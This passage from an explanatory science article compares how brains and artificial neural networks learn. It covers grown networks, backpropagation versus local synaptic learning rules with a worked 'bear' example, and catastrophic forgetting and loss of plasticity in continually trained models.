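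Neural developmental programs, which Elias Najarro and colleagues introduced in 2023, are closer to biology. They are small networks that control growth. Each artificial cell exchanges signals with its neighbours and runs a copy of the same program, which determines whether the cell divides and how it connects. In 2024, Erwan Plantec and colleagues extended the approach by letting networks add and remove connections while performing a task. Rewiring helped when rewards changed or networks had to adapt quickly. Both projects used simple control problems that conventional networks also solve.

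Two studies from 2026 test growth on a larger scale, though still with small networks. In *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution*, Stuy and Weddington (2026) evolved networks that searched for food in a simulated world. Some genomes contained growth rules like those biologists use to describe plants, and others listed every connection. After 1,000 generations, the best networks grown from rules collected an average of 3,802 pieces of food, compared with 1,388 for those built from lists. In a new maze, the scores were 2,455 and 422. When populations began with rule-grown networks but then evolved as lists, most of the advantage disappeared, so it came mainly from mutating the rules. However, both kinds of network were evolved, so the experiment supports compact genomes only as a way to make selection efficient. Gradient training doesn't have the problem they solve.

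The other study, *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026), tested whether grown networks benefit from changing after they have grown. Each network grows from a single cell on a grid, using a genome of 54 numbers. Simulated chemicals spread, cells divide, and axons follow the chemical signals to their targets. The researchers grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested how well they could balance a pole. About 95 per cent did poorly, and only 769 were nearly perfect.

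The researchers then let connection strengths change with activity during the task, but kept the wiring fixed. This plasticity hardly helped the networks that performed poorly. Among the moderately good ones, 93 per cent improved when each network had the plasticity settings that suited it best. Using the best single group of settings for all of them lost 86 per cent of the benefit. Plasticity also helped when gravity suddenly doubled halfway through a trial. Switching plasticity on only at that moment preserved about two-thirds of the benefit, so the networks were adapting to the change.

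The results were different when evolution could shape both growth and plasticity. The task was to swing up a two-part pendulum whose lower part suddenly became twice as heavy. Over 30 runs, networks evolved without plasticity reached a median score of 0.786, compared with 0.775 for networks that could also evolve plasticity. The networks without plasticity also reached 0.75 sooner, in three generations instead of ten. Evolution had found wiring that worked with both weights, so plasticity could add little.

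That outcome is easier to understand because the same change came at the same moment in every trial. Inherited behaviour can evolve to handle a change that regular, as it has in animals that prepare for winter, whereas a person has to learn the particular language spoken around them. Medvid and colleagues connect their result to earlier work by Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler, who showed that inherited behaviour can beat learning when a lifetime is too short for learning to help. By that reasoning, a long childhood and an unpredictable environment favour plasticity, and the pendulum task had neither.

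Medvid and colleagues also built random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as their competent ones. Only 0.56 per cent of these were competent, compared with 4.7 per cent of the grown networks. Growth therefore produced useful wiring more often, although the two groups also had different distributions of connection strength within a similar range. The study did not train any network by gradient descent, so it cannot show whether growth would still be an advantage in networks trained that way.

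### Waves and critical periods in fixed networks

Training can include some parts of brain development without changing a network's layout. Andrew Ligeralde and colleagues (2023) pretrained an image network on films of retinal waves, some recorded from animals and some simulated. Without using any natural images, this pretraining made the network much better at recognising objects that had moved to a new position. It improved ordinary image classification only slightly. The network seems to learn from the waves that neighbouring points belong together, an assumption already built into the architecture of many image networks.

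Infants first see the world blurred, with weak contrast and colour. In 2025 Zejin Lu and colleagues trained image networks on pictures that became clearer in the way an infant's vision does. The order of the training data alone made the networks rely more on shape and less on texture than conventionally trained ones, and cope better with distorted images.

Even networks with fixed wiring can have critical periods. In work first released in 2017, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained image networks on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the switch came early, the networks recovered fully. If it came after 140 passes through the data, their error rate stayed above 18 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for networks that had never seen blurred pictures, even though all the networks then had the same long training on sharp ones. Turning the early pictures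 upside down did no such lasting damage. The researchers also measured how strongly the networks' outputs depended on their connections. This dependence rose early in training and then fell, much as synapse density does in a child, although no connections were added or removed.

Michael Kleinman and colleagues (2024) found critical periods in an even simpler kind of network, whose neurons only multiply and add. They concluded that the network's depth and the structure of its data can produce these periods. But when Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one language and then another, the late start did not make the second language harder to learn, although it does for people. The researchers had to make the parameters resist change partway through training to imitate the human pattern. Some critical periods may therefore be a side effect of learning in stages,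 while others need a separate mechanism that limits change, as maturing inhibition does in the brain.

### What would count as a benefit of growth?

If a grown network beats a fixed network of the same final size, the fixed network may just have had too few connections or too little training. A better test would give both the same data and total computation, allow the fixed network to be several times larger, and repeat the comparison on harder problems. If the grown network's lead shrinks as the fixed one gets larger, growth saves resources. If the lead widens as problems get harder, however large the fixed network is, growth improves the rate of learning. To show that growth lets a network learn something a fixed one can't, the fixed network would have to keep failing at it even with far more resources than the grown one used.

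The test should also check whether a simpler change has the same effect. For example, the grown language models reasoned better, but in 2025 Saunshi and colleagues obtained a similar benefit in models of fixed size by adding a term to the loss that encouraged different layers to resemble one another. Gradient descent therefore did not need growth to acquire the useful bias. No experiment has yet compared networks grown from a compact genome with larger networks trained by gradient descent in this way.

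## Do synapses learn better than backpropagation does?

Learning in the brain depends on many synapses changing strength in useful directions. Backpropagation calculates how the final error depends on every parameter in a network. A synapse receives much less information, mainly the activity of the two neurons it joins and whatever chemical or electrical signals reach it. Some neuroscientists nevertheless think that synapses follow a better learning rule, which would help explain why people need so few examples. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, suspects that backpropagation is the better rule.

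### Correcting one mistake

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates credit assignment with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The bear should now expect less sound but just as much smell.

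Their model has one input neuron for the sight of the river, one hidden neuron, and two output neurons for sound and smell. All three weights start at 1 and the input is 1, so both outputs are 1. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it starts at 0.5.

Backpropagation starts from the errors, which are 1 for sound and 0 for smell. The slope for each output weight is that output's error times the hidden neuron's activity, which gives 1 for the sound weight and 0 for the smell weight. To get the slope for the input weight, backpropagation multiplies each error by its output weight and adds the results (1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1). With a learning rate of 0.2, the input and sound weights fall to 0.8, so the predicted sound drops to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But the predicted smell also drops, to 0.8, because it depends on the same hidden neuron.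 It falls to 0.76 after another step before recovering.

A synapse could also learn from a single reward signal that reaches the whole network, such as a release of dopamine. Suppose every synapse randomly strengthens or weakens by 0.01, and the signal carries the resulting change in the loss. Each synapse estimates its slope by dividing that change by the change in its own weight. If the input and sound weights both rise, the loss rises by about 0.02, and both synapses estimate a slope of 2 when the true slope is about 1. If one rises and the other falls, their effects cancel and every estimate is about zero. The smell weight has a true slope of zero, but in half of all trials its estimate is 2 or −2 because the other two weights changed the loss. Each synapse's estimates average out to its true slope over many trials, but no single trial gives the right slope for all three.

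As with an evolution strategy, averaging out the noise takes about as many trials as there are parameters. For 10¹⁴ synapses and one trial a second, that would take three million years. Varying the activity of whole neurons instead of single synapses would cut that to about 3,000 years. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett likewise says that learning from dopamine and similar chemicals works but is inefficient, because all the synapses get the same signal.

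### Why brains probably don't run textbook backpropagation

Backpropagation would avoid this noise, but it is hard to see how a brain could carry it out. In the bear's network, the change to the input weight depends on the strengths of the output weights. Axons carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, each exactly as strong as the corresponding forward connection. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

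Timing is another difficulty. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) points out that backpropagation needs two separate phases and has to store each neuron's activity from the forward phase for use in the backward one. A brain receives sights and sounds constantly and cannot stop perceiving while it works out which synapses contributed to its last mistake. In backpropagation, each weight change also depends on all the neurons downstream, whereas evidence from the cortex suggests that a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, perhaps adjusted by a chemical signal.

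Hinton has long resisted some of these objections. Neurons send all-or-nothing spikes instead of exact numbers, but he argued in 2016 that the randomness of these spikes could help a network generalise, much as engineers add noise on purpose. In 2020 he and Timothy Lillicrap, with others, suggested that feedback connections alter neurons' activity, and that synapses could use the resulting differences as approximate error signals. By 2022 Hinton saw no convincing evidence that the cortex sends error derivatives backwards or stores activity for a later pass. The radiology researcher David Wack still defends something closer to textbook backpropagation. He proposes that loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, time alternating forward and backward cycles (Wack, 2026).

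Even if the brain does not use backpropagation, that would not show that backpropagation is worse than the brain's own method. *Brains and backprop* observes that if evolution could not have invented backpropagation, the brain would lack it even if it were better than what evolution found.

### What synapses might do instead

**Feedback alignment**, which Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, sends errors back through fixed random connections. In the bear's network, a feedback connection of strength 0.5 would move the input weight in the right direction, half as far as backpropagation does. A strength of −0.5 would move it the wrong way at first. But during training the forward weights come to roughly agree with the feedback, without any copying, which makes the errors useful. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment did much worse than backpropagation on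 ImageNet. Better-matched feedback may help. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes how random fluctuations in activity could provide it by letting distant synapses align without communicating directly.

**Predictive coding** gives the network separate neurons for errors. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the error neurons signal the difference. The other neurons then adjust their activity until the total error is as small as possible, and each synapse changes in proportion to the activity on its two sides. The theory predicts that some neurons signal errors rather than features of the world. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, a 2018 study of the brain areas that recognise objects, found activity consistent with this. Predictive coding still needs matching forward and backward weights.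 Song and colleagues argue that both weights in a pair receive the same changes, so they stay equal if they start equal, and grow closer if old differences slowly decay.

**Dendritic error signals** would rely on the neuron's shape. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive sensory input near the cell body and feedback from other brain areas on distant branches. If the distant branches handle errors, the neuron can receive sensory input and error signals at the same time, without a separate phase for each. This theory predicts that the branches carry information that the cell body lacks, that this information differs from neuron to neuron, and that blocking it prevents learning.

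These proposals overlap. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model that learns continuously, with adjustable feedback strength. The model behaves much like backpropagation when feedback is weak, but strong feedback first pushes the neurons towards the activity they should have had.

### Changing the activity before the synapses

Song and colleagues call that second kind of learning prospective configuration and argue that it is better than backpropagation. Predictive coding networks naturally learn this way if their activity has time to settle. Earlier researchers had tried to suppress the effect to imitate backpropagation more closely.

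In the bear's network, the input and both outputs are fixed at their correct values while the hidden neuron settles. All weights equal 1, so the hidden neuron's activity would match the input at 1, the missing sound at 0 and the smell at 1. It settles at the average, ⅔. This leaves errors of −⅓ at the hidden neuron, −⅔ at the sound output and +⅓ at the smell output. Each weight changes by the error at its receiving neuron multiplied by the activity of its sending neuron and the learning rate of 0.2. The smell weight increases, which compensates for the hidden neuron's lower activity.

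| One step of learning | Input weight | Sound weight | Smell weight | Predicted sound | Predicted smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Global reward, half of trials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Global reward, a quarter | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
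| Global reward, a quarter | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Song and colleagues measure the side effects by the cosine between the direction the outputs moved and the direction of the target. In this step it is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for prospective configuration. If training continues, the predicted smell falls no lower than 0.93 under prospective configuration, compared with 0.76 under backpropagation. However, at the same learning rate prospective configuration is slower, taking five steps to halve the predicted sound, while backpropagation takes three.

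Song and colleagues then compared the two rules on a range of tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each rule separately. Most of the tests used FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Prospective configuration did better in all of the tests.

| Situation | Test | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | Up to 15 layers, 60 pictures per category | Error fell faster, and the gap widened with depth |
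| One example at a time | Weights change after every picture instead of every 32 | Faster learning and a lower final error |
| Few examples | Smaller training sets | Lower error |
| Two tasks in turn | Five categories each, switching every four updates | Less forgetting and faster relearning |
| Changing labels | Five of ten labels shuffled every 64 passes | Lower average error, by a particularly large margin |
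| Colour photographs | CIFAR-10, ten categories, 80 passes | Lower error |
| Control problems | Balancing a pole and two similar tasks | More reward during training |

These comparisons are based on the number of training examples and ignore computation. Settling usually took about 60 rounds of activity changes for every change of the weights, and each round takes roughly as much computation as a forward and a backward pass. On the colour photographs, Song and colleagues changed the weights in each of 16 rounds and also let backpropagation make 16 changes per batch. This makes the comparison of computation fairer, but engineers would not normally train a network by repeating each batch 16 times in a row.

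The networks were also kept small, most with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, because large networks classify over 95 per cent of the clothing correctly with either rule, which leaves no room for a difference. So the advantage may shrink when a network has more neurons than it needs, as a brain does.

Song and colleagues also offer evidence from human behaviour. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way if the background was blue and the other way if it was red. After people felt the "blue" force with a red background, they moved differently on blue trials, even though they had not just seen blue. A small network with prospective configuration did the same. The force activated the hidden neuron for the blue context, and the connections from that neuron then changed. With backpropagation, the neuron stayed inactive and its connections did not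 change. But a network trained by backpropagation on many such tasks might also infer the context from recent events, as language models infer rules from a prompt. The behaviour shows that people infer a context before they adapt, but it is weaker evidence about how their synapses change.

### Do these rules work in large networks?

Settling becomes harder as networks get deeper. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) identify two reasons in *μPC*. First, settling is like rolling to the bottom of a valley. The valley is longer and narrower in wide or deep networks, and becomes more so as training goes on, so the activity needs more rounds to reach the bottom. Second, signals can fade or explode as they pass through the layers. If each layer shrinks a signal by 10 per cent, about a millionth of it is left after 128 layers.

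Innocenti and colleagues' method rescales every layer to keep the signals at a steady size. They used it to train predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, which they believe no one had done before with a local rule, and got results competitive with the best earlier ones. But the tasks were recognising handwritten digits and clothing, which need far fewer layers, and the narrow valley remains. They also show that in one type of simple network, their version of predictive coding computes the same changes as backpropagation, so at least in that case, making the rule work at depth removes its supposed advantage over backpropagation.

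*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) still describes training more than ten layers on a dataset as large as ImageNet, "let alone large language models", as the main challenge for local rules. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (August 2026) reported that no strictly local rule had matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model with comparable computation. The methods that had come closest still sent some kind of error signal through the network.

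Researchers have spent decades refining backpropagation and the chips that run it, so past results don't compare it fairly with less mature methods. Engineers may also be designing too much of the learning machinery themselves. MIT researchers argue that a plausible model of the brain should organise its own learning machinery, and *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes their network that does so, starting from random connections and a few simple rules.

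A predictive coding network gives the same outputs as an ordinary network with the same weights, so any solution that one learning rule finds is also available to the other. The advantage of a better rule would therefore most likely be faster learning. The widening gap in Song and colleagues' deeper networks hints at such an advantage, but their experiments used at most 15 layers and a few hundred pictures.

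### Learning a place in one visit

The standard theory of synaptic learning goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire. In the usual modern version, the two neurons must repeatedly be active within milliseconds of each other. This makes it hard to explain how an animal can remember where it met a predator after a single encounter.

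Jeffrey Magee's laboratory found a faster process in the hippocampus, the brain's main centre for memories of events. The branches of a neuron there sometimes produce a plateau potential, a voltage surge lasting up to a few hundred milliseconds. After a single plateau, a silent neuron can become a place cell, which fires when the animal returns to the spot where it was during the plateau. When the researchers triggered plateaus themselves, the cells later fired at that spot 99.5 per cent of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience*.

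This process is called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. A synapse that was recently active seems to keep a chemical tag for several seconds, and a plateau strengthens all the tagged synapses at once. In slices of brain tissue, pairing input with a plateau five times made the synapses about three times as strong. Input that came almost four seconds before the plateau still had an effect. Because the animal was running, the cell later fires as the animal approaches the place as well as when it is there.

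This solves part of the credit problem by connecting an event to what happened seconds earlier, but it doesn't explain how the brain selects the neuron that gets the plateau. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* presents evidence that a neighbouring region, the entorhinal cortex, guides the changes. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* treats the plateaus as arriving more or less at random. Random selection is good enough for storing a memory, since any unused neuron will do, but it would not identify which connections in a many-layered network caused an error.

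Gradient descent can also store a single example if the step is large enough, but a large step is likely to disturb other knowledge. The hippocampus adds a place to store the example quickly with little disturbance. Researchers are also unsure how widely the brain uses this process. Most of the evidence comes from animals learning locations, and the neuroscientist Daniel Dombeck has found it in only some hippocampal cells.

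### A different error signal for each neuron

To look for error signals, researchers need to know what each neuron should be doing, which they don't know during ordinary behaviour. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by assigning neurons their roles. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and used their activity to rotate a picture of stripes on a screen. Activity in one group turned the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned them away. The mouse got a reward when the stripes reached the target. Six mice learned the task.

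The researchers recorded each neuron's cell body and its distant branches at the same time, and calculated how much stronger or weaker the signal in the branches was than expected from the cell body's activity. In all six mice, this difference moved in opposite directions in the helpful and unhelpful neurons, whereas a single global signal would have moved it the same way in both. When the stripes turned towards the target, the branches of the helpful neurons were relatively more active and those of the unhelpful neurons relatively less active. The pattern reversed when the stripes turned away.

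In a second set of mice, Francioni and colleagues activated inhibitory cells that quieten the distant branches. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best evidence so far that the cortex sends different teaching signals to different neurons.

The evidence has limits. The signals were weak, predicting success before the outcome of a trial with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They followed changes in the error rather than its size, unlike the signals in standard backpropagation. They may also help with the task from moment to moment without changing any synapses. Quietening the branches also made the neurons less active, which could itself have disrupted learning. Because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment doesn't show whether the brain can pass an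 error back through several layers, which is the hard part of credit assignment.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. At the Allen Institute, mice learned to raise the activity of a single neuron in the motor cortex in about 30 trials, or five minutes, and few other neurons changed as much (Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Credit Assignment During Learning*). Learning through random variation and one global reward should take far longer to single out one neuron among many thousands, unless only a few were active at the time. Researchers have long suspected that special fibres deliver error signals to each cell in the cerebellum, which fine-tunes movement. *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task* found that 82 per cent of the cells recorded there were more active after an error than after a reward.

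This evidence suggests that the brain is more like a gradient-trained network than the objections to backpropagation implied. If synapses do receive individual error signals, the brain's learning rule is probably related to backpropagation, which makes it a less likely source of a large human advantage.

### Hinton's argument for backpropagation

Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that a brain has 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has. He concluded that backpropagation might be a much better learning algorithm than the brain's, because it stores more knowledge in fewer connections.

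Published estimates support the observation. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, and a brain has about 425 times as many synapses. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated from experiments that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, this model could store 470 billion bits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits. By these figures, the model could hold about 470 times as much knowledge as a person, and about 200,000 times as much per connection.

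But a synapse is not quite a parameter, and most synapses do not store facts. Many serve sight, movement and other skills that Landauer's estimate leaves out, so a count of all synapses overstates the number that store facts. The count may also understate what each connection does. Halilovic reports in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* that a single neuron can do several computations at once in its branches. Even if only one synapse in a hundred stored facts, a brain would still have four times as many fact-storing connections as Qwen3 has parameters in total.

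The more serious problem is that nobody has learned enough to use up their brain's capacity. People can't remember facts they never came across, and a ten-year-old has about a million synapses for every word they have heard. The Qwen3 model had about 150 tokens for every parameter, so it had to compress an enormous amount of text into limited space. The brain has plenty of space but has to draw the right conclusions from little experience. Hinton himself has described the two as solving these different problems. His comparison therefore shows that backpropagation is very good at compression, but gives little evidence about which rule would learn more from a child's experience.

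Energy efficiency is also a separate question from the quality of the learning rule. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 1,750 kilowatt-hours over ten years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 1.287 million kilowatt-hours, over 700 times as much. But that training used about 3 × 10²³ operations, the same as the middle estimate for a brain's first ten years. On those figures, the whole difference is in energy per operation, and a chip as efficient as a brain could have trained GPT-3 by backpropagation with the energy a brain uses in ten years.

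The learning rule may still determine which energy-efficient chips engineers can build. Backpropagation has to store activity and move errors between distant parts of a machine, and on many chips moving data uses more energy than calculating with it. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) suggests that local rules could reduce this data movement and let all layers update at once, if suitable hardware existed. Song and colleagues expect that analogue circuits, in which physical currents settle by themselves, could make prospective configuration faster than backpropagation. A learning rule can therefore suit a brain, which has to learn from single events on 20 watts, even if backpropagation performs better in a data centre.

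## Can gradient-trained networks go on learning for a lifetime?

A person keeps learning with the same brain for decades, while the parameters of a large language model usually stop changing before the public ever uses it. Three separate problems keep networks from learning for a lifetime:

- **Catastrophic forgetting.** Training on something new overwrites what the network already knew.
- **Loss of plasticity.** After very long training, a network gets worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers the old.
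- **Frozen weights.** Developers stop training a model when they release it. They could carry on, but the other two problems give them good reasons not to.

### How new learning overwrites old

A neuron with two inputs, two weights and no bias is enough to show forgetting. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent on task A raises them to 1. Training on task B then raises the first weight to 3 but doesn't change the second, because its input is zero and so its gradient is zero. The neuron now outputs 4 on task A, which is as far from the right answer as the 0 it output before training.

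| Training, in order | Weights | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A, B, A, B | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B mixed | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |

The neuron could have learned both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 solve both. Training on B alone missed that solution because the loss for B doesn't include errors on A. Each further round of training on A and then B halves the remaining error, which is why developers shuffle their training data instead of presenting one subject after another.

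Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported in 1989 that a network forgot sums involving the number one when it learned those involving two. Current language models have the same problem. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one at a time, to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, including one about a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained it on two fixed wordings of each fact, it ended up correctly answering only 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 facts. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46 per cent.

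Unexpectedly, varied examples of new facts also helped the model remember an old one. In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. It later answered about 46 per cent of questions about the first fact correctly if the ten later facts had come with varied examples, and about 8 per cent if they had come in fixed wordings. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Narrow, repetitive training therefore seems to cause most of the forgetting.

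After later training, the model could no longer use some of the facts it had learned, but much of that knowledge remained. Even when it failed every question about a fact taught in fixed wordings, it still assigned a raised probability to a plain statement of that fact. A median of 69 per cent of the original increase remained.

### Losing the ability to learn

Psychologists noticed around 2000 that trained networks can become worse at learning, but the problem got much less attention than forgetting. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, drew attention to it by training networks on far longer sequences of tasks than most researchers had tried. They paired the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network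 on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others.

On early tasks the networks got up to 88 per cent right. By the 2,000th task they did about as badly as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. An earlier version of the study reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. The tasks did not get harder, and each test covered only the categories the network had just studied, so neither difficulty nor forgetting can explain the decline.

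In a second experiment, a network learned 100 categories of photograph, five at a time, and kept practising the old ones. At first its earlier training helped it beat networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than theirs. The worst failure came in training a simulated ant to walk by reinforcement learning. Although its environment stayed the same, the ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed every attempt.

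Dohare and colleagues found that several changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. A common type of neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. If training pushes that sum below zero for every example, all the slopes become zero and gradient descent cannot revive the neuron. In a test with 800 tasks, up to a quarter of the neurons died this way. With Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, about 60 per cent did.

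The surviving weights also kept growing. This can slow learning, because a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise links lost plasticity to growing parameters. It also distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new training data from those that fit it but do badly on unseen examples.

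The researchers' fix, continual backpropagation, adds a little selection to gradient descent. It scores each neuron by how strongly it affects the next layer and occasionally replaces the one with the lowest score. The new neuron gets random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not initially change the network's output, and it cannot be replaced for a set number of updates, which gives it time to learn something useful. In a layer of 512 neurons, the method replaced one neuron about every 200 updates. This prevented the decline in both image experiments, and with slight weight decay it kept the ant improving throughout.

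Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is "not enough" by itself and needs a random component. They also write that the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning", which is compatible with the first claim because the repaired method is still almost entirely gradient descent. But the first claim is too strong for some of their own results. Plain weight decay, which adds no randomness, let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. It was less successful with the ant and in the test with 800 tasks.

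### Does it affect large language models?

The tasks in these experiments usually changed abruptly, which may have exaggerated the problem. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a network to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, with new labels for each task. With sudden changes, its accuracy on the training pictures fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. A small language model showed the same pattern.

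Gradual change may not always be enough to keep a network learning. Dohare and colleagues also saw learning decline on a problem that changed slowly, although that network had only five hidden neurons. Some changes in real life are also abrupt. Someone who moves abroad, for example, may suddenly have to cope with a new language.

The best evidence on language models comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). The researchers trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. At first, training on the other languages helped. Eventually every model learned Vietnamese more slowly, though the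 effect was small. Learning also slowed in three of the smaller models when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so sudden switches between languages were not the only cause.

The number of tokens before the decline grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.83, so a model ten times as large can process about 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. The formula predicts that the decline starts after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

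This roughly matches an earlier finding in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). A model with a billion parameters did over 2 per cent worse after fine-tuning if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion. But part of the decline came from a different problem, forgetting. Longer pretraining had made the parameters more fragile, so the same amount of change destroyed more of the old knowledge. When the smaller model was taught to interpret images, longer pretraining did not harm the new skill, but it did harm some of the old ones.

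It is unclear whether today's largest models have reached the point of decline. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. The formula puts the point of decline at 164 trillion training tokens based on all the parameters, or 23 trillion based on only those used per token. The model trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is between the two predictions. Both predictions extrapolate far beyond 314 million parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on a series of tasks and found that later tasks became only mildly harder to learn.

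Resetting neurons may not work as well in language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found inactive neurons, growing weights and malfunctioning attention (the mechanism that draws on earlier parts of the text), but none of these consistently tracked the decline in the models' ability to learn. The model with 12 million parameters kept getting worse at learning after its share of inactive neurons had stopped rising.

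### How brains keep what they learn

A brain also has to change its connections without losing what they store. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that it does this with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores individual events quickly, helped by the one-trial synaptic changes that create place cells. The cortex slowly learns what many events have in common. The hippocampus replays its memories to the cortex, mixing new experiences with old ones much as a developer shuffles training data.

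The effects of hippocampal damage support this division. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of Henry Molaison, known for decades as patient H.M. Afterward, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he remembered much of his early life and could still learn a skill such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror.

There is also direct evidence of replay. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that place cells that had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again in the sleep that followed. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the brief bursts of activity in which most replay occurs, by stimulating the hippocampus as soon as each burst began. The rats then learned the layout of a maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at slightly different moments.

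Artificial networks benefit from replay too. DeepMind's 2015 program for playing Atari games stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. Without replay, its score on *Breakout* fell from 317 to 10. Forgetting was only part of the reason, since consecutive moments in a game are also too similar to be good training examples.

Brains protect individual synapses as well. Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan found in 2009 that when mice learned a new movement, their neurons grew new spines, and a small fraction of these lasted for most of the animal's life. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink the spines that had grown or strengthened as mice learned to balance on a rotating rod. The mice lost the skill, but they kept it when the researchers instead shrank spines associated with a different task.

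Another experiment that year made mice forget much as networks do. Joseph Cichon and Gan found that running forwards and running backwards activated different branches of the same neurons in the motor cortex, so each task changed its own group of synapses. When they silenced certain inhibitory cells, both tasks often activated the same branches. Learning the second task then weakened synapses that the first had strengthened, and the mice got worse at the first. Inhibitory circuits normally prevent this interference by keeping the tasks on separate branches.

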